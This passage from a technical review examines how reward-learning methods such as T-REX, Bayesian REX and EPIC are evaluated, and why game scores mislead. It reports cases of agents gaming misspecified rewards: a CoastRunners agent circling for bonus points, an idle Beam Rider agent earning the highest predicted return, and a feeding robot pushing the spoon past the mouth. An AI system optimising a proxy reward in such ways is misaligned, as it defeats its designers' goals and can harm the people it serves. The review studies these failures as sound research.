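Learning from the time ranking beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases, as often as learning from the true ranking did, and scored higher than the true ranking in four. Brown and colleagues say it also beat the imitation methods in every case except Ant 2, but in their own results GAIL scored higher in Hopper 3, at 12.6.

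The learner in this test was a program that the team trained on the true reward, so every update was meant to raise its return. If the method were applied to people, who can get bored, it would assume that each player's later games are better and that her goal stays the same. Suppose a newcomer to Ms. Pac-Man scores 300, 700, 600, 1,200 and 1,100 points in her first five games. Ranking the games by time puts eight of the ten pairs in the right order. Then she tires, or runs into a ghost on purpose to see what happens, and scores 500 in her sixth game. Now only nine of 15 pairs are in the right order, an error rate of 40%. In tests with artificial ranking errors, T-REX performed well on Hopper only up to an error rate of about 15%.

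*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) points out that people may also still be discovering their preferences while they demonstrate. A player might begin by chasing points and later find that she enjoys hunting ghosts. A time ranking would treat her later games as better attempts at one fixed goal, even though she may not have improved at either. The paper proposes modelling the demonstrator as a learner, and finds that it is harmful to assume that a learning demonstrator's behaviour stays constant.

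Neither Brown and colleagues nor the studies of noise ranking tested time rankings on Atari or on people. The existing collections are not ideal for this. The Atari-HEAD players already knew their games, so they had less to learn, although their compulsory breaks should have limited fatigue. Beginners playing the same game repeatedly would suit the method better, if the recordings identify each player and the order of their games.

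### Newer methods and human data

Crowley and colleagues' SPLASH is the closest successor to D-REX that uses human demonstrations. People played a simulated game of capture the flag between boats, choosing tactics such as "attack" or "defend" instead of steering. SPLASH copies these choices and adds noise to them. Copying tactics is easier than copying steering because the software carries out each tactic, but a researcher has to program the tactics first.

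SPLASH also discards pairs in which the noise ranking contradicts the game's outcome, such as when a noisy copy captures the flag and a cleaner one does not. This guards against the ranking errors described above, but it brings the score back into training. Crowley and colleagues report that SPLASH's rewards tracked performance and progress while D-REX's tracked them poorly, and they transferred a learned policy to real boats. Given the pruning and several other changes, these results don't show that noise alone can rank human play.

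*Imitating the Imperfect* uses differences between demonstrators instead. It assumes that everyone mixes the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions. Suppose 80% of one player's moves are good and 30% of another's, and each contributes the same number of moves. A good move then has a 73% chance of coming from the first player, and a bad move a 22% chance. A network trained to predict who made a move can therefore help separate good moves from bad. Its predictions don't show which group is the good one, because swapping the labels fits the data equally well, so the method needs at least one expert judgement.

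The experiments covered simulated control tasks, with demonstrators whose expertise ranged from 10% to 90%, or from 5% to 15% in a harder version. The method outperformed competing methods and came close to methods trained only on the optimal demonstrations. Its main assumption would fit human game players poorly. If one person plays for points and another explores, their moves differ because of their goals, but the method would have to treat that difference as one of skill.

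Kim and colleagues drop comparisons altogether and replace the ranking with a limit on how far the demonstrator can fall short of the best possible return. For a human Atari player, the most obvious source for that limit is the game score, but using it would again give the method some information about the reward it is meant to learn.

In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) combine adversarial imitation with rewards for exploring and for departing from the demonstrations in unexpected ways. They report that their agent beats the demonstrator on Atari, but they model the demonstrator as a single fixed expert policy, which describes a trained agent better than a person. They also acknowledge that curiosity can lead an agent to pursue an objective that the demonstrations never implied. In a game where exploring earns points, such an agent could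 outscore the player without inferring what she wanted.

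## What a high game score shows about the learned reward

In many games, an agent can score well without a good reward, although researchers who judge a learned reward by the agent's score assume it can't. A player has to stay alive to earn points, and earning them usually brings something new onto the screen. An agent trained only to survive, or only to reach new screens, can therefore collect points as a side effect.

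### Playing well without the score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 48 Atari games. The agent predicts what will happen next, and its reward is the size of its error:

$$r_t=\|f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\|^2$$

Here $\phi(x_{t+1})$ is a compact description of the next screen, and $f$ is the prediction of it from the current screen $x_t$ and action $a_t$. Familiar situations are easy to predict, so they give little reward. The team hid the end-of-game signal as well as the score, because that signal can reveal the goal. They note that in Breakout, rewarding the agent with one point for each step it stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

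Burda and colleagues ran two versions of the curious agent on all 48 games, and the better one outscored random play in 75% of them. In Breakout, each broken brick leaves a less familiar pattern, while losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. Curiosity therefore rewards the agent both for hitting bricks and for keeping the ball in play. The researchers suggest that points and novelty tend to coincide because game designers guide players from one new thing to the next. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones.

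A year later, *Mega-Reward* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2019) rewarded the agent for control instead of surprise. The method divides the screen into 16 cells and estimates how strongly the agent's past actions influence each one, directly or through other objects. In Breakout, the agent controls the paddle directly and the ball indirectly, by hitting it with the paddle. The reward is the increase in total control from one step to the next.

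These agents never had access to the score, but they greatly outperformed PPO agents trained on it in 8 of 18 Atari games and came close in 2 more. They also greatly outperformed professional human players in 7 games and came close in 2. Song and colleagues call this human-level play, which is generous because the agents fell short in the other 9 games. When a game ended with a flashing screen, the agent could learn to get itself killed, because the flashing looked like control over everything on the screen.

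The comparison with PPO is more important for testing IRL. The PPO agents had the correct reward by definition, yet in eight games an agent with a different reward scored much higher. A wrong reward can be easier to learn from than the right one, for example because the agent receives it at almost every step but rarely scores points. So if a researcher ranks two learned rewards by their agents' scores, the less accurate reward can rank higher.

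Song and colleagues acknowledge that if the game's points changed sign, their agent would probably do worse than random play. A method that learns from ranked demonstrations, such as T-REX, should cope with this change, because the ranking would reverse too. Researchers could test T-REX by reversing only the ranking. If the agent still scored well, its points would not be coming from the ranking.

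Both studies are several years old and mostly concern games in which dying sets the player back and progress is visible. Intrinsic objectives have done less well in open-ended play, as in Lidayan and colleagues' study of Crafter.

### Beating demonstrations without seeing them

The next table compares T-REX with two agents that used no demonstrations: the agent that Brown, Goo and Niekum rewarded only for survival in their D-REX experiments, and Song and colleagues' control-seeking agent.

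| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Survival reward | Mega-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,584 | 1,363 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 69 | 225 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −5.3 | −3.3 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 17,074 | – |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 1 | 645 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 624 | – |

In six of the seven games, at least one of these two agents beat the best demonstration that T-REX learned from. In Beam Rider, the survival agent also scored well above T-REX. Some of the margins over the demonstrations are small, and the three studies trained their agents differently. Still, outscoring the demonstrator is weak evidence that a method inferred the demonstrator's goal.

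Survival is an especially relevant comparison for T-REX because it passes each learned reward through a sigmoid function. A network that had learned nothing and assigned 0 to every screen would give the agent a reward of $\sigma(0)=0.5$ at every step, which rewards it for staying in the game. The survival column therefore roughly estimates what T-REX would score with such a network. By this standard, Enduro is T-REX's most convincing result, since a car that only stays in the race scores nothing.

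### Predicted and true returns

Brown and colleagues also compared T-REX's learned rewards with the score directly. They plotted learned return against true return for playthroughs of widely varying quality, including some far better than any demonstration. If the learned reward extrapolates well, the two returns should keep rising together beyond the best demonstration. They did in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but the match was poorer in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero.

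The study's largest improvement over the demonstrations came in Q\*bert, where the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration even though its learned reward was one of the least accurate. The agent had found a repeatable way to earn points by luring Coily, a snake that chases the player, into jumping off the pyramid. None of the demonstrations contained this trick. The learned reward may have favoured it for a reason other than the points, such as removing a danger and prolonging the game.

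In Pong, the learned reward favoured long, undecided games. Every demonstration ended in defeat, and the better ones probably differed mainly in how long the player held out. An agent that prolongs the rallies loses fewer points, which is enough to improve on a score of −6. The error limits the agent's score only once it is good enough to win, because the learned reward gives it little incentive to do so.

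The team also looked for the screens with the highest and lowest learned rewards. In Enduro, the highest reward went to the car passing another and the lowest to the car falling behind, which fits the aim of the game. In Seaquest, the highest reward went to a submarine with no threats nearby. That is sensible to value, but it is closer to a reward for safety than to one for shooting enemies and rescuing divers.

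A close match between learned and true returns can be misleading, because the learned reward may measure little besides how long a game lasts. If a typical screen has a positive learned reward, longer games have higher learned returns whatever happens in them. Good players usually last longer, so the two returns rise together.

### An idle agent with a high predicted return

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, demonstrated this problem with a successor to T-REX called Bayesian REX. T-REX fits one reward function to the ranking, whereas Bayesian REX draws a sample of 200,000, in which functions that explain the ranking better appear more often. It first reduces each screen to 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$. A reward function is then a list of 64 weights, $w$, and the return of a game is

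$$\hat J_w(\tau)=w^{\top}\sum_{s\in\tau}\phi(s)$$

The sum over screens is the same for every reward function, so the software can quickly evaluate an agent under all 200,000 sampled functions. The team reports the mean predicted return and the 5th percentile, the return that the agent exceeds under 95% of those functions.

The experiments used the same 12 demonstrations per game as T-REX. In Beam Rider, they evaluated four agents of increasing skill, all trained on the true score, and a fifth agent that did nothing.

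| Agent | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Idle | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 | 99,994 |

Across agents A to D, the true score has a correlation of 0.998 with the predicted return and 0.997 with the number of steps, so these four agents can't show whether the learned reward measures good play or just time. The idle agent can, because it never scored but lasted until the emulator stopped it. It had the highest predicted return. Its predicted reward per step was only about a nineteenth of D's, but it played for 34 times as many steps.

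The 5th percentile did reveal the problem. A ranking barely constrains the value of an uneventful moment, so some of the sampled functions made it slightly positive and others slightly negative. Over 100,000 steps, these small differences added up to a very wide range of predicted returns.

This warning sign was less reliable in Breakout. An idle agent that never released the ball had a 5th percentile of 1.0, slightly above that of the weakest ordinary agent. An agent trained on the most probable reward function scored 401 points but had a 5th percentile of −370. A cautious user who judged agents by this percentile would have chosen the idle agent over the best player. No demonstration had scored above 32, so the ranking contained no evidence about play at the 401-point level.

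The team then added one game by each agent to the ranking, with the strong agent's game at the top and the idle agent's at the bottom. The strong agent's 5th percentile rose to 289, and the idle agent's mean fell from 41 to −5. Two comparisons were enough to produce these changes, but someone had to know which games to compare and which were better.

Comparing games of equal length avoids the problem. Brown, Coleman and colleagues recorded 1,000 steps of human play of Beam Rider in each of four styles.

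| Style | Mean predicted return | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Playing well | 12.4 | 1,092 |
| Trying, but playing badly | 10.7 | 396 |
| Moving and shooting, but avoiding hits on enemies | 8.4 | 176 |
| Not shooting, and seeking enemy bullets | 6.6 | 0 |

The predicted returns are in the right order, so the learned reward captures more than survival. The third style is especially informative because it looks like real play. But the gaps between the returns are too small, since the player who scored nothing still has more than half the predicted return of the best player. This doesn't affect the order when all games are equally long, but when they aren't, it lets an agent earn a high return by waiting.

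### Rewards that follow the wrong feature

More data does not necessarily solve these problems. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues trained reward functions for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons, while T-REX used at most 66 ranked pairs per game. A program made the comparisons using the true reward. The team then tested the learned reward functions on new comparisons and used these functions to train the robots.

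| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot shows how a reward can be accurate on comparisons and still fail. The correct reward rises as the spoon gets closer to the mouth, but the learned reward rose as the spoon moved from front to back. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where both rewards increase. Past the mouth, the correct reward falls while the learned one keeps rising, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

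The team also ruled out the possibility that training had failed to optimize the learned reward. In all three tasks, the failing robot earned a higher return under the learned reward than a robot trained on the true reward did. In feeding, the failing robot's return was 277, compared with 124 for the other robot.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the angles of the robot's joints, greatly improved results on the reaching task. Atari researchers can't do this as easily, because the input is the whole screen. T-REX masked the car's race position in Enduro, but the paper's analysis shows that the learned reward depended partly on the odometer. Distance driven and cars passed usually increase together, so a high score can't show which of them the network rewarded.

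*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a similar case from CoinRun, a game in which the player runs through a level to pick up a coin. The coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right rather than to get the coin. Both goals lead to the same score as long as the coin stays there.

### Comparing two rewards without training an agent

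*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that judging a reward by an agent's behaviour can mislead in two ways. An agent may fail to learn from a correct reward, as may have happened to T-REX in Montezuma's Revenge. It may also behave well under a wrong reward if it never meets a situation where the error matters. The paper proposes measuring the distance between reward functions directly, with a method called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

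EPIC treats two reward functions as identical if they always lead to the same best play. It therefore ignores the scale of the rewards and any potential shaping, which assigns a value $\Phi(s)$ to every state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a long game these additions cancel out, except for an amount that depends only on the starting state.

EPIC first removes any shaping from a reward function $R$:

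$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, so the bracket contains three averages. They are the average reward for leaving the new state, for leaving the old state, and for all moves. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted functions over a sample of moves and converts it into a distance:

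$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(C(R_A),C(R_B)\big)}{2}}$$

In an invented game with two rooms, at each step the player stays where she is or moves to the other room, and she earns a point if she ends the step in the treasure room. The discount factor is 0.5, and all four moves are equally common in the sample. The shaped reward uses a potential of $\Phi=2$ for the treasure room and $\Phi=0$ for the outside room.

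| Move | Treasure | Treasure, shaped | Changing rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay outside | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the treasure room | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Leave the treasure room | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Stay in the treasure room | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the shaped version, the average reward is 1 for moves that start outside, −1 for moves that start in the treasure room, and 0 overall. The adjusted reward for entering is therefore $2+0.5\times(-1)-1-0=0.5$. The adjusted rewards for all four moves are −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, the same as for the unshaped version. The distance between the first two reward functions is therefore 0, even though they look quite different.

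The third function rewards changing rooms, and its adjusted rewards are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Their correlation with the first function is 0, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71. A reward for avoiding the treasure room would be at the maximum distance from the first function, which is 1. If the game started outside and ended after one move, an agent trained on the treasure reward and one trained on the room-changing reward would get the same score, but EPIC would still distinguish the two rewards.

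The same reasoning applies to T-REX's reward for missing bricks in Breakout, where the game itself pays once for each brick. Let $n$ and $n'$ be the number of missing bricks before and after a step, and suppose that every brick is worth one point. A reward of $n'$ on every step can be rewritten as

$$n'=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}(n'-n)+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),\qquad \Phi(s)=-\frac{n}{1-\gamma}$$

This is the game's own reward, multiplied by a constant and then shaped, so a reward for visible progress can be correct until the first wall is cleared. The two rewards stop being equivalent when a new wall appears and $n'$ resets to zero.

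Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze, where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained agents from scratch on each reward function, both in the original maze and after moving the wall. Returns closer to zero are better. They computed the distances between reward functions from a sample of random play.

| Reward function | Distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
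|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Adversarial IRL trains agents along with its rewards. In the original maze, these agents had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the returns from training on the true reward. These returns made the learned rewards look good, but new agents trained on the same rewards failed. The rewards were apparently adequate along the first agents' routes and poor elsewhere.

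The last reward function, "Mirage", is designed to defeat the test. It is correct everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random play hardly ever reaches that spot, so the EPIC distance measured on random play is tiny, but an agent trained on Mirage does badly. With a mixture of random and expert play, the distance rises to 0.397. EPIC, like the game score, can only detect errors in the situations that the sample covers.

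This would be harder in Atari because the first step of EPIC pairs states at random, so it may require the reward for an impossible move, such as from a full wall of bricks to an empty one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues against this pairing because a learned reward is inaccurate on moves unlike those in its training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the case where the sample contains few of the possible moves, which is true of any collection of recorded games.

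### Hiding a score or having none

Shah, Wild and colleagues, who designed the Minecraft competition BASALT, reject the usual test more fundamentally. Their paper, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), argues that games such as Atari's reveal the goal, because an agent that plays wrongly gets stuck or dies. Besides the curiosity results, it cites an experiment with the one-legged robot Hopper. An imitation method whose reward was the same constant at every step still reached about a third of the expert's return, because the environment rewards staying upright.

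They also argue that a reward function is only evidence of what its designer wants. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle forever collecting bonus points without finishing the race. They expect any hand-written reward for most real tasks to be a rough proxy at best.

BASALT's judges read a written description of the task, watch videos of two agents, and choose the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill turns these choices into scores. The organisers used human judges and TrueSkill again in 2022, according to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023).

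A task with a hidden score is also less realistic than a task with no score, because researchers can still use the hidden score, as T-REX's designers did to pick the best training runs.

A known reward allows exact measurement. Shah and colleagues concede that the human judgements used in BASALT can't be replicated exactly and that judges may overlook things that matter. BASALT also tests only behaviour. Contestants can use almost any method, including copying, so a winning agent need not have inferred a reward at all. If it did infer one, there is no true reward to compare it with. For IRL, losing that comparison is worse than a lack of realism, because researchers who can't check the learned reward function still face the evaluation problem that the games were meant to solve.

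Gleave and colleagues suggest a compromise in which benchmark makers learn a stand-in reward from a very large set of human data and compare other methods' rewards with it. This would allow measurement on tasks such as building a house, although the stand-in could have its own errors.

### Checks for a convincing result

The easiest check is to run agents that play at random, do nothing, or are rewarded only for surviving, under the same conditions as the main agent. Random play scored higher than T-REX's average in Video Pinball. An agent's score is evidence about its learned reward only to the extent that it exceeds these baselines' scores.

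Researchers should also report every training run. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 600 points and a standard deviation of 200, the best run would average about 770. An agent that only matches a 600-point demonstration on average could therefore appear to beat it by 28%. Researchers who need to select one run could choose it by its learned return, which is available even when there is no score.

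The learned reward should then be tested on ranking games better than any it was trained on, using clips of equal length. Kurin and colleagues' collection is well suited to this because T-REX learned Q\*bert from 12 of its low-scoring human games, and it also includes far better ones. This test would require no further training. Adding recordings of people who only pretend to play, as in Beam Rider, would make it harder to pass by accident.

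When an agent scores badly, the comparison from the robot study can help show whether the learned reward or the training is at fault. For example, T-REX's agent scored zero in Hero. Researchers could calculate a skilled Hero player's return under the learned reward and compare it with the agent's. If the player's return is higher, training failed to find play that earns a high learned reward. If it is lower, the learned reward is wrong.

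The most demanding check is to keep the learned reward fixed and train a new agent in a changed version of the game. The goals that could explain the original score must lead to different behavior in the new version. In Space Invaders, for example, a programmer could stop the aliens from shooting and descending. Survival would then require no effort, and only an agent rewarded for hitting aliens would have a reason to fire. Minecraft's random worlds aren't enough of a change, because diamonds are always deep underground and an agent rewarded for digging down would still find some. Placing diamonds near the surface would show whether the learned reward is for collecting diamonds or for digging down.
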